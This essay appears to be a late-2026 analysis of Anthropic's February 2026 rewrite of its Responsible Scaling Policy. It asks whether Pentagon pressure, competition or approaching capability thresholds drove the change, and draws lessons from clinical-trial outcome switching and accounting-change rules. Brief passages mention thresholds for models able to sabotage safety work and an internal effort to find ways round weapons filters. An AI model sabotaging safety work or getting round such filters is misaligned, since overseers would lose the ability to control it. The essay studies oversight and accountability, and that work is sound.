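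The denials do little to settle this. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), which preserves an early version of CNN's story, says it was not clear whether the change and the meeting were related. In the updated version, Duffy and Eadicicco cited an unnamed source who called them "separate and unrelated". The spokesperson they quoted on the record talked about transparency and did not mention the Pentagon. Anthropic did tell the Wall Street Journal that there was no link, but it would have had reason to say so whether or not one existed.

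The amount of work involved is better evidence. Along with the new policy, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under it, which runs to more than 100 pages. TIME had also spoken to Kaplan before its story appeared that afternoon. Nobody could have written the policy, the Roadmap and the report between a meeting and 3 pm that day, so the ultimatum itself almost certainly did not shape the text.

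The wider dispute is harder to rule out because it had been running since at least December. The Roadmap goal of 19 February is little help, since it predates the ultimatum by five days but came weeks after the raid on Venezuela. It also concerns a different subject, a plan for Anthropic's own testers to find more ways round its weapons filters than all the participants in its reward programme for outsiders. The goal still provides some indirect evidence, because Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the Roadmap was incompatible with the old policy. If he is right, Anthropic was already preparing to abandon the old approach when it set the goal.

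If Karnofsky's date of February 2025 is right, the idea came about ten months before the first known request from the Pentagon. He published that date only on the day of the rewrite, but he says he collected private feedback on previews, so some people should be able to confirm at least part of his account. METR could say when it saw its early draft. If staff were reading similar texts by late November, as Mowshowitz's report implies, the main content probably existed before the Pentagon's question about missiles.

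But a draft is only a proposal until the board approves it. Mowshowitz also reported that the directors had approved the rewrite only very recently, which suggests that they voted during the dispute. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence what motivated them.

Hegseth, however, was demanding changes to the limits on how the military could use Claude, while they approved changes to the RSP, which deals with catastrophic risks from the models themselves. One possible connection is that the old policy might one day have required Anthropic to withdraw a model that the armed forces relied on, and a military customer could well object to that. But nobody has reported that Hegseth raised it.

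Anthropic's later refusal makes it even less likely that the rewrite was a concession to the Pentagon. The company put a $200 million contract at risk and accepted a damaging label to keep its two limits. It would be odd to do that while also giving the same official something he had not asked for. But the refusal came after the rewrite, so it cannot rule out that some directors had hoped to improve relations with the Pentagon.

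A change can count as a capitulation even if pressure affected only its timing, so the date needs to be considered separately. The raid and the deadline were eight working weeks apart, or 40 weekdays. If Anthropic had picked one of those days at random, the chance of picking the day of the ultimatum would have been 1 in 40. But any other day in the final week would have looked almost as suspicious, and the chance of picking a day in that week was 5 in 40, or 1 in 8. Coincidences of that size are common, and this one depended as much on Hegseth's schedule as on Anthropic's.

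The Pentagon therefore very probably did not cause the change in content, and it probably did not determine the date of the change, although the evidence on the date is weaker. The paper on which the board voted would settle both points if it shows the date of the vote, the text the directors considered, the reasons they were given and the planned release date.

### Did competition cause the change?

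Anthropic writes that the new approach was "driven by a collective action problem", in which a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

A stated reason isn't always the real one, but Anthropic did not invent this argument in February to excuse a decision it had made for other reasons. The exception for unsafe rivals was in the policy by March 2025, and the original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped METR develop in 2023, suggested a similar clause. Semafor also noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

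The new policy is unusually direct about what Anthropic would do without competition. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise for when its close competitors can already make such a case. So by its own account, the company would have kept a duty to pause if its rivals had been far behind or equally careful.

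Karnofsky, who sees design flaws as the main reason for the rewrite, might object that this overstates the role of competition. Some of the flaws he describes have little to do with rivals. In his view, the old policy may have led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights and neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements. It also set goals so far out of reach that teams could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual progress and hope the deadline never came. Those flaws could well have led Anthropic to introduce Risk Reports and a Roadmap even without competition.

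They do not explain the loss of the unconditional pause, though, and a rewrite for design reasons alone would probably have looked different. On the pause, Karnofsky writes that slowing down might be a good idea if Anthropic could be assured the rest of the industry would behave similarly, which he thinks implausible. He also expects a pause in the current climate to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

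By the but-for test, Anthropic capitulated to competition when it dropped the unconditional pause, though that does not make the decision wrong. The change was planned before any particular product that a rival launched in early 2026, since the competitive pressure was constant and the drafts were older. Anthropic also rewrote the rule before it needed to invoke the old exception. It admitted in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals took over, "has not yet arisen".

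The evidence does not show how much of the concern was commercial. CNN reported that Anthropic's announcement described the old policy as a possible hindrance in a fast-growing market, but the announcement contains no such statement. Anthropic wrote that it had met the ASL-3 standard with a reasonable burden on its operations, that this might not hold for higher levels, and that some of the requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action. The Center for AI Safety sees the rewrite as part of a trend in which AI companies weaken their commitments as the profits at stake grow. That may be true, but a company that believes it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer has both safety and commercial reasons to make the same decision.

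Karnofsky openly gives weight to both business needs and risk reduction. He thinks Anthropic would not be competitive if it gave business needs almost no weight compared with risk reduction. The most useful missing document would be his first written proposal from early 2025, with the leadership's replies. The critics' reading would be much stronger if that exchange was mainly about lost customers and fundraising. Anthropic's reading would be much stronger if it was mainly about who would lead the field during a pause.

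### Did approaching thresholds cause the change?

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the company's two thresholds for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. But the company said that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already said much the same in the documents accompanying Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

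In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the threshold at that level with two others. One is much higher and covers models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The other covers models with the opportunity to sabotage safety work. An outsider who compared the two texts could reasonably suspect that Anthropic had removed a threshold its models were about to reach.

The suspicion is much less plausible given that Anthropic was already doing most of what the threshold demanded, so it would have gained little by avoiding it. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had identified and reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6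 with the February notice.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve the necessary security in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Given this prospect, he felt pressure to judge that models fell short of the thresholds. Outsiders can't check how strong that pressure was, but his account is more believable than a denial would be because it is unflattering to his employer.

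Anthropic has also been fairly frank about the timing, writing in its announcement that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. Its difficulties with biological weapons suggest a reason for that timing. It could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A company in that position could have faced a pause without evidence strong enough to persuade anyone else to pause too.

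So Anthropic probably rewrote the policy when it did, rather than a year or two later, because its models were approaching the thresholds. This brought closer the day when keeping the old promise would hurt the company, largely because competitors would not have stopped. It was not a separate outside pressure, since learning that a model has become more capable is not a demand from anyone. The missing evidence is Anthropic's internal forecasts, as they stood while Karnofsky was making his case, of when it would cross each threshold. Successive drafts of its capability assessments would also show whether anyone had softened a conclusion to avoid a pause.

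### The argument in late 2026

In October, eight months after the rewrite, Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, listed it among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, alongside the company's huge spending on computing power and a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state AI laws. Amodei replied at length. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, but he defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and summarizes the exchange.

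Amodei also offered his own list of decisions that had made the company safer at a commercial cost, including its support for California's safety law, its strong filters against biological weapons and its clash with the Pentagon. These decisions show that Anthropic sometimes accepts commercial losses for its principles. They are weaker evidence about the February rewrite, because a company can resist a government and still give way to its competitors. Amodei's broader defence is consistent with the verdict on competition. He argued that a company sets a far more effective example to the industry when it is at the frontier, and a company that believes this always has a reason not to pause alone.

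Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by the end of November criticism was growing among AI safety advocates, once the company's closest allies. Calvin's complaint about the RSP concerns what Anthropic is now free to do, so it does not depend on whether anyone forced the company to rewrite the policy in February.

Anthropic used that freedom to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan. The rise covers only one day's trading, and a pause in releases costs less than a pause in training, but it is some evidence that investors won't always punish restraint.

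Anthropic amended the RSP in April to make clear that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Amodei writes in his November essay that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic showed in November that it was willing, but since February its policy has required much less of it. It can end a voluntary pause without amending anything or explaining the decision in a changelog.

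## How clinical trials handle protocol amendments

In February 2026 outsiders could reasonably suspect Anthropic of removing a threshold because its models were about to reach it. Medical researchers face much the same suspicion when they change a clinical trial's plan, called a protocol, partway through, and regulators, ethics committees and journals have built a system for dealing with it. The protocol specifies a primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the share of patients alive after a month. A protocol amendment is a formal change to the protocol after its approval. Amendments are often sensible, because researchers learn about a disease while studying it, but changing the primary outcome can also make a failed trial look successful.

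### Why it matters what researchers had seen

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. So if 1,000 trials each test a useless drug on one outcome, about 50 will produce a statistically significant result by chance.

Now suppose each trial measures five unrelated outcomes, and the researchers decide which one to call primary after seeing all the results. The chance that at least one outcome is significant is

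1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%.

About 226 of the 1,000 useless drugs will now appear to work. If the published paper reports only the outcome on which the drug appeared to work, it will look just like the paper from an honest trial.

Switching outcomes even once makes a false success more likely. If the researchers keep the original outcome when it succeeds and replace it with one alternative when it fails, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost double the 5% readers expect. This calculation treats the two outcomes as independent. Outcomes in a real trial usually overlap, since patients who recover quickly are also less likely to die, so the true increase is smaller.

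The error rate rises because the choice of outcome depends on the results. Researchers who switched outcomes because of a coin toss or data from someone else's trial would normally still have a 5% chance of a false success. An auditor therefore usually only needs to know what the researchers had seen when they made the change, which is much easier to document than their motive.

### The safeguards in order

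The first safeguard is registration, in which researchers enter the trial's planned outcomes in a public database before enrolling anyone. One such database is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. Researchers don't control the date on the entry, so they can't later claim they had planned different outcomes. The international standard for running trials, set out in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), treats timely registration as part of a trial's transparency, and several countries require it by law.

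Researchers can edit their entries, however, so the registry also keeps the earlier versions. Without that history, a team could change its entry to match its results and then point to the match. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* studied trials at German university hospitals. In 41 of 292 trials, the primary outcome had changed after the trial began but the final registry entry agreed with the published paper, so a reader who checked only that entry would have missed the change.

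A registry entry is short and leaves many choices unspecified. An outcome such as "time to recovery" is ambiguous until researchers decide how to count patients who die before recovering. They record such decisions in the protocol and in a statistical analysis plan, which describes the calculations they will do. These documents are most useful to an auditor when each version has a date and refers to the previous one. When a protocol is amended, American rules require the sponsor (the organization responsible for the trial) to describe the change and cite the date and number of the submission that contained the old protocol.

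The next safeguard is approval by people outside the research team. Under US federal regulations (21 CFR 312.30), a sponsor in the later phases of testing must file an amendment for any change that significantly affects the participants' safety, the study's scope or its scientific quality. Examples include raising the dose and dropping a control group or a test meant to monitor safety. The sponsor may make the change only after it has submitted the amendment to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ethics committee has approved it.

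The FDA does not have to approve the amendment, though it can halt a trial whose plan is clearly deficient. The ethics committee therefore does much of the reviewing. The European Medicines Agency's guideline recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest lies outside medical science and one who is independent of the institution. Only members independent of both the investigator and the sponsor should vote. The committee should date its decisions, give its reasons to the researchers in writing and keep minutes. It must show these records to regulators on request, but the guideline does not give the public a right to see them.

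As an exception, researchers may change the trial at once if participants face an immediate hazard, and notify the regulator and the committee afterwards. This exception covers only changes that remove the hazard, so a sponsor cannot use it to drop a precaution that has become inconvenient.

Blinding is the most direct safeguard against outcome switching. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is receiving the drug and who a placebo. Researchers may see that some patients are recovering quickly, but they can't tell whether those patients are on the drug, so they can't pick the outcome that favours it. A data and safety monitoring board can still watch for harm, because this committee of outside experts may see the results by treatment group while the trial is running.

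Finally, researchers are supposed to declare any changes when they publish. Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting trials. Its 2010 version asked researchers to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the revised checklist, quotes the principle that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". Researchers can change a trial's primary outcome and still comply with CONSORT, as long as they report the change and explain why they made it.

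### The remdesivir trial

A well-known test of these safeguards was ACTT-1, a double-blind trial that the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) began in February 2020. It compared the antiviral drug remdesivir with a placebo in patients in hospital with Covid-19. The registered primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, measured on a seven-step scale from death to being at home with no limitations.

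In late April the government and Gilead Sciences, which makes remdesivir, announced that the drug worked, reporting time to recovery as the outcome. The BMJ's *Remdesivir in the plague year* (2020), an opinion article, pointed out that the registered outcome had changed on 16 April and that neither announcement mentioned the change. It also objected that the original outcome had focused on the most severe consequences of infection, including death, while the new one reflected only the mild end of the scale.

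Critics on social media found the change by comparing versions of the registry entry, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci's announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020). Few mainstream journalists had noticed it. The trial stopped enrolling patients on 19 April, three days after the change appeared, so anyone relying on the registry alone would think that NIAID had switched outcomes when most of the results were already in.

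Other records put the decision more than three weeks earlier.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | NIAID registers the seven-step scale at day 15 as the primary outcome |
| 21 February | First patient enrols |
| 1 March | First amendment splits one step of the scale in two, making eight |
| 20 March | Eight-step scale appears in the registry |
| 22 March | Statisticians propose time to recovery instead |
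| 1–2 April | Second amendment makes the change final |
| 16 April | Time to recovery appears in the registry |
| 19 April | Enrolment ends |
| 27 April | Monitoring board reviews results |
| Late April | Public announcements |
| 22 May | First paper discloses and explains the change |

The first amendment was also slow to reach the registry. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, a systematic review, dates the registry change to 20 March, 19 days after the amendment. The second amendment took two weeks. Two similar delays look more like slow paperwork than an attempt to hide one embarrassing change, though they do not prove that paperwork was the cause.

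In the first paper, Beigel (2020) and the trial's study group report that trial statisticians proposed the change without knowing which patients had received the drug and without having seen any outcome data. At that point 72 patients had enrolled, about 7% of the eventual total of 1,063, and nobody had carried out an interim analysis. The statisticians proposed the change because new information from outside the trial suggested that Covid-19 lasted longer than doctors had thought, so assessing patients only on day 15 might be too early.

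KQED's *Remdesivir*, a republished investigation by the medical news site STAT, gives a slightly different account. It describes a conference call among members of the NIAID team and puts enrolment at 77. Clifford Lane, NIAID's clinical director, said that he and his team had seen early results from studies in China and worried that the trial could fail even if the drug was effective. On this account, the team wanted an outcome with a better chance of success, which sounds less innocent than the paper's version. Choosing a more sensitive outcome is still legitimate if the choice does not depend on the trial's own results, and the Chinese patients were not in the trial.

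Most of the evidence about blinding comes from NIAID itself, but the enrolment dates provide a partial check. A patient had to enrol by about 8 March to reach day 15 by 22 March, so many of the 72 patients had probably not reached the day when the original outcome would be measured. Someone who broke the blinding rules would therefore have learned very little. Inspectors could check the enrolment dates against hospital records, without relying on the statisticians' account of what they knew.

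The FDA also reviewed the change when deciding whether to approve the drug. In *Clinical Review*, its medical reviewer, Chan-Tack, judged both amendments reasonable, citing how little anyone knew about the disease in February, later evidence that it ran a longer course, the timing of the changes and the double-blind design.

The most persuasive evidence came from the old outcome, which the second amendment kept as the "key secondary" outcome that the team still had to measure and report. On the new outcome, patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 11 days, against 15 on the placebo. On the old one, their odds of being in a better condition on day 15 were 1.5 times as high, a result that chance would produce only about once in a thousand trials of a useless drug. So the switch had not rescued a failed trial. Lane told STAT this, but by late May readers could check it in the paper. The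 final report, *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* by Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, gave very similar figures.

Changing a trial's primary outcome for outside reasons can still bias the results if the monitoring board has already been checking the old outcome. When a board stops a trial early, the patients on the drug happen to look unusually well on the old outcome. If the two outcomes are correlated, the new one will tend to look good then too. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025) worked out how to correct for this bias in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*. In a simulated trial modelled on ACTT-1, where the correlation was about 0.7, the drug had to beat the placebo by 2.09 standard errors when the trial stopped, instead of the usual 1.96. ACTT-1 itself did not need the correction, because its board never did an interim check of whether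 the drug worked. Patients enrolled so fast that the trial had passed its planned final total of 400 recoveries by the board's meeting on 27 April.

Time to recovery may still have been the wrong thing to measure. Peter Bach of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center told STAT that the trial should have established whether the drug saved lives. Steven Joffe, an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought NIAID had probably acted properly in offering the drug to the placebo patients but did not find the new outcome compelling. In ACTT-1, 11.4% of patients on remdesivir and 15.2% of those on the placebo died by day 29, a difference that could have been due to chance.

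In a later World Health Organization trial of 5,451 patients, 11.0% of those given remdesivir died in hospital, compared with 11.2% of those who were not. In the FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, Rubin concluded that the drug had at most a small effect on deaths, but that the larger trial did not refute ACTT-1's findings on recovery. The critics who wanted a trial focused on deaths therefore had a good argument about the choice of outcome, even though the suspicion of cheating was almost certainly wrong. Karnofsky draws a similar distinction for safety frameworks when he asks people to judge a revision on its merits. In ACTT-1, outsiders could properly debate the choice of outcome only after the records had largely ruled out cheating.

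NIAID could easily have avoided much of the suspicion by updating the registry on 2 April and mentioning the change in its announcement.

### How often researchers switch outcomes silently

ACTT-1 was unusually prominent and unusually well documented. The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from *COMPare*, a University of Oxford project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). The team checked every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 by five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed CONSORT. For each of the 67 trials, the team compared the outcomes the researchers had specified before the trial began with those in the published paper. When the two differed without explanation, the team asked the journal to publish a correction letter.

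The team's letters described the discrepancy and the breach of CONSORT, but did not speculate about why it had happened or whether it would harm patients. If the trial's researchers had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported and did not judge the reason.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
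| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

The finding that 58 of 67 trials (87%) needed a letter probably overstates the problem, because trials often measure a dozen or more secondary outcomes and one missing or undeclared outcome was enough for a letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* reported almost every primary outcome correctly but still received 20 letters. More worryingly, 13 trials, about one in five, left out at least one of their primary outcomes. Researchers also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per paper without declaring them as new. They declared only about 14% of their additions.

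The journals had publicly promised to uphold CONSORT, but they mostly declined to publish letters from outsiders showing breaches of it. Two rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a study's main results. Several editors did not seem to realize that CONSORT allows changes as long as the researchers declare them.

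The checks were slow but reliable. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. The team published its working so that researchers and editors could challenge it, and learned of only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. It also followed its own rule by declaring in its paper the two outcomes it had added to its study after the start.

Studies of other trials have found similar problems. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the typical study found a discrepancy in the primary outcomes of 31% of trials. Eight of those studies also examined whether switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results, and found that it did in about half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes that researchers had measured.

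The German study suggests that examining the full registry history reveals even more changes. In 55% of its 292 trials, the primary outcome changed between the start of the study and publication, and in 23% the change was major. Comparing only the latest registry entry with the paper would have revealed a difference in 41% of the trials.

*Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* examined a sample of early Covid-19 trials and found that 19 of 87 registry entries had changed their primary outcome. The published papers justified only eight of those changes. The paper reporting the ACTT-1 trial did explain why its primary outcome had changed.

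Many of the changes counted in these figures may have been as innocent as NIAID's. A registry comparison shows that an outcome changed after the trial began, but not what the researchers knew at the time. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports an association between changed outcomes and significant results. Cherry-picking would produce that pattern, but so would replacing insensitive outcomes with better ones. Distinguishing the two requires more detailed records, such as when the change was proposed and whether the trial was still blinded, and most trials do not publish these as fully as ACTT-1 did.

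### From outcomes to capability thresholds

Like a trial's primary outcome, a capability threshold is supposed to settle in advance what a result will mean. A researcher who changes the primary outcome after seeing the data can choose one that shows an effect. A company usually benefits when a test finds no dangerous capability, so if it revises a threshold after seeing a model's test results, it can choose one the model doesn't reach.

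Suppose a company has five tests, each of which would detect a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the framework specifies one test in advance, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time. If the company may choose which test counts after seeing all five results, a dangerous model can pass whenever at least one test misses the danger. If the tests are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real tests of the same ability overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

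Moving the threshold is worse than switching outcomes. A researcher who switches outcomes still needs at least one of them to come out well by luck, but a company whose model scores 62 against a limit of 60 can raise the limit to 70.

Most of the safeguards have some equivalent for frameworks, but the equivalents are weaker.

| Safeguard in trials | Nearest equivalent for a framework | Main weakness |
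|---|---|---|
| Registration before enrolment | Publishing a threshold before training the model it will judge | Companies may revise it during training |
| Public history of registry edits | Changelog | The company keeps it |
| Dated protocol and analysis plan | Dated plan for each test | Many thresholds depend on judgement |
| Approval by an independent committee | Vote by the board | The company's own directors decide |
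| Blinding | Drafters who have not seen the model's results | Companies test their models continuously |
| Declaring changes in the final paper | Listing changed rules in each risk report | No editor can insist on it |

Blinding is the hardest trial safeguard to reproduce for AI. A trial has a clear beginning and end, and its results stay hidden until someone reveals them. An AI company tests its models during training, before release and afterwards. Each model tends to resemble the one before, so staff who know how the last one performed can often guess how the next one will. For example, the people who rewrote Anthropic's policy in February 2026 clearly knew how its latest models had done against the old threshold for AI research.

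Keeping the drafters away from the results would not be a complete solution either, because a team that had seen none of them would probably write bad thresholds. NIAID's statisticians could improve their trial using what doctors elsewhere had learned about Covid-19, without knowing how patients on remdesivir were doing. But someone writing a threshold for dangerous models needs a fairly good idea of what current models can do and which tests have stopped working, and much of that knowledge comes from the company's own testing.

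A company could still adopt a partial form of blinding by fixing the threshold for each model before training begins and applying any later revision only to the next model. This would prevent the most blatant abuse, which is loosening a threshold to clear a model that has already crossed it. It would do less to prevent slower changes, since a company could loosen a threshold before training a model it expected to cross it. The rule would also need an exception for thresholds found to be too lax, or it would force a company to ignore a danger it had just discovered.

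In clinical trials, the immediate-hazard rule lets researchers add protections before getting approval, but not remove them. A framework could likewise let a company tighten a safeguard the same day but require it to wait for review before weakening one. This is harder to apply when a revision does both. Anthropic's February rewrite dropped the unconditional pause and added public risk reports, so under such a rule the company would have had to split the revision into parts or treat all of it as a weakening. Treating all of it as a weakening seems safer, since otherwise a company could attach a minor new duty to a major concession and skip the wait.

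The most useful practice to copy from ACTT-1 is probably NIAID's reporting of the old outcome alongside the new one. After changing a threshold, a company could keep testing its models against the old one for, say, a year and publish both results. If no model crosses the old threshold in that time, the change made no practical difference, and outsiders have much less reason to be suspicious of it. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, outsiders know which model benefited and can ask the company to defend the decision. They can reach either conclusion without finding out what the drafters knew or intended.

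Judging a model under both the old and new versions of a framework would not always work. Companies sometimes drop a test because every model now passes it or because its results are meaningless, and repeating such a test would waste effort. A threshold that relies on expert judgement is also harder to keep in use than a numerical scale, because the same staff would judge the model under both versions and could adjust the old verdict to match the new one. But where the old test can still be run, it costs little compared with developing a model.

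A version of COMPare for frameworks would also take little work, because there are far fewer frameworks than trials in the Oxford team's sample. The team's approach would suit frameworks well, since it recorded whether people had declared their changes without arguing about their motives. Given the team's experience with the journals, though, auditors of frameworks would need somewhere to publish that did not depend on the companies' consent.

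Blinding hides results from the people who write the rules, but it does not hide the demands of investors, customers or governments. Even perfect blinding would therefore leave the suspicion that these demands led to a rule change. The people who gave up Anthropic's commitment to an unconditional pause would have known about their competitors even if they had never seen the company's test results.

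## How accounting rules handle changes of policy

Blinding cannot work for a company's accounts, because the managers who choose how to measure profit usually know roughly what the profit will be, what investors expect and what lenders require. Accounting rules instead require managers to disclose how much a change of method alters the reported figures, so that readers who distrust their motives can at least see what they gained from the change.

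### Policies, estimates and errors

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes accounting rules for companies in much of the world outside the United States. Its main rules on changes of policy are in *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8). The American equivalent is ASC 250. Both standards distinguish between changes of policy, changes of estimate and corrections of errors.

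An accounting policy is a principle or method that a company uses to prepare its accounts, such as how it values unsold stock. An accounting estimate is an amount that the company cannot measure exactly, such as how much its customers will fail to pay. A prior period error is a mistake or omission in earlier accounts, caused by the company failing to use, or misusing, reliable information that it had or could reasonably have obtained at the time.

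| | Change of policy | Change of estimate | Correction of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | New method of valuing stock | Expecting machines to last longer | Adding a warehouse that the company forgot to count |
| When IAS 8 allows or requires it | A new standard demands it, or it makes the accounts more relevant and still reliable | Circumstances change or new information arrives | The company discovers a material error |
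| Earlier years | Company restates them under the new method | Company leaves them alone | Company restates them without the error |
| Disclosure | Nature, reasons and effect on each line | Nature and amount | Nature and effect on each line |

ASC 250 groups these slightly differently. According to Deloitte's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections*, the standard includes another kind of accounting change, in which a different set of businesses reports together, and does not count correcting an error as an accounting change.

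Managers often have reason to prefer the label "estimate", because a change of estimate does not alter figures the company has already published. A change of policy does alter them, and it needs a justification. Correcting an error means admitting that the earlier accounts were wrong.

Suppose a company buys a machine for $800,000, expects it to last eight years and charges $100,000 a year against profit. After four years, $400,000 remains to be charged. The company then decides that the machine will last another eight years, so it charges $50,000 a year and its annual profit rises by $50,000. As in a clinical trial, the treatment of this change depends largely on what people knew and when. If the decision rests on new evidence about wear, it is a change of estimate. If the engineers had said from the start that the machine would last twelve years and the managers had ignored them, the original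 estimate was an error, and the company must restate the earlier years if the amounts are material.

When a change is hard to classify, the IASB tells companies to treat it as a change of estimate, which is the lighter option. For safety frameworks, the opposite default would be safer. If a company raises a capability threshold and calls it a clarification, outsiders should treat it as a change of policy unless the company can show that the old text already meant the same thing.

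The distinction between errors and policies would also have helped in October 2024, when Anthropic responded to a late round of evaluations by lengthening the interval allowed between rounds. An accountant would record the late tests as a failure under the old rule and justify the longer interval separately, because a new policy does not correct an old error. Similarly, BDO's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* treats a company's switch from an unaccepted accounting method to an accepted one as correcting an error, even though the method has changed.

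### Restating earlier years

Readers need to compare a company's accounts from one year to the next, so companies may not change an accounting policy just because another permitted method gives a more attractive profit. Under IAS 8, a voluntary change must make the accounts more relevant to readers while keeping them reliable. American companies must show that the new method is "preferable".

A company that passes the test must disclose what it changed, why the new method gives better information, and how much each affected line item changed, for the current year and every earlier year in the accounts. It must also apply the new method retrospectively. The Journal of Accountancy quotes the American definition of this as applying the method to earlier periods "as if that principle had always been used".

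Suppose a shop buys 100 heaters at $10 each and then another 100 at $14, and sells 100 of them at $20 each in its first year. In the second year it buys 100 more at $16 and sells all 200 in stock, also at $20. Under the first-in, first-out method (FIFO), the shop assumes that it sells its oldest heaters first. Under the average-cost method, it assigns each heater the average cost, which is $12 in the first year.

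| | FIFO | Average cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 sales | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Year 1 cost of heaters sold | $1,000 | $1,200 | +$200 |
| **Year 1 profit** | **$1,000** | **$800** | **−$200** |
| Year 2 sales | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Year 2 cost of heaters sold | $3,000 | $2,800 | −$200 |
| **Year 2 profit** | **$1,000** | **$1,200** | **+$200** |
| **Profit over both years** | **$2,000** | **$2,000** | **$0** |

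Suppose the shop uses FIFO in the first year and switches to average cost in the second. If it left the first year's figure alone, profit would seem to rise from $1,000 to $1,200, and the two years would add up to $200 more than the shop earned. Restating the first year removes the double counting. But the restated profits are $800 and $1,200, which look like growth of 50%, while FIFO shows no growth. Restatement can make the trend more flattering, so readers also need the last column of the table, which lets them work back to the FIFO profit of $1,000 in each year.

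The industrial company Honeywell made a much larger change of this kind in 2010. *Voluntary Changes in Accounting Principle* (Keune, Keune and Quick, 2017) reproduces its disclosure. Honeywell had been spreading large gains and losses on its pension plans over several years, and it began to recognize them in the year they arose. Restating 2009 under the new method cut that year's profit from $2,153 million to $1,548 million. It also reduced retained earnings, the profits built up over all earlier years, by almost $3.5 billion. Honeywell's reason, that the old method delayed bad news, is respectable, and the new method exposes later profits to market swings. But the change also moved into past years some losses that would otherwise have reduced future profits.

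Until the mid-2000s, American companies that changed an accounting policy usually left earlier years' figures unchanged and included the whole accumulated effect in the current year's profit. The energy company PPL's change to its pension accounting in 2001 added $10 million to a profit of $221 million. The current rule prevents such a boost, but companies can still choose a method that makes their past results look worse.

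### The auditor's letter

An American listed company that voluntarily changes an accounting method must also file a preferability letter, in which its independent auditor judges whether the new method is "preferable under the circumstances" (Code of Federal Regulations). The company files the letter once, with its first quarterly or annual report after the change, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017). It needs no letter for a change that a new standard requires, or for a change of method that counts as a change of estimate. Changes in the method of calculating depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on machines and buildings, needed a letter until the mid-2000s but now count as changes of estimate.

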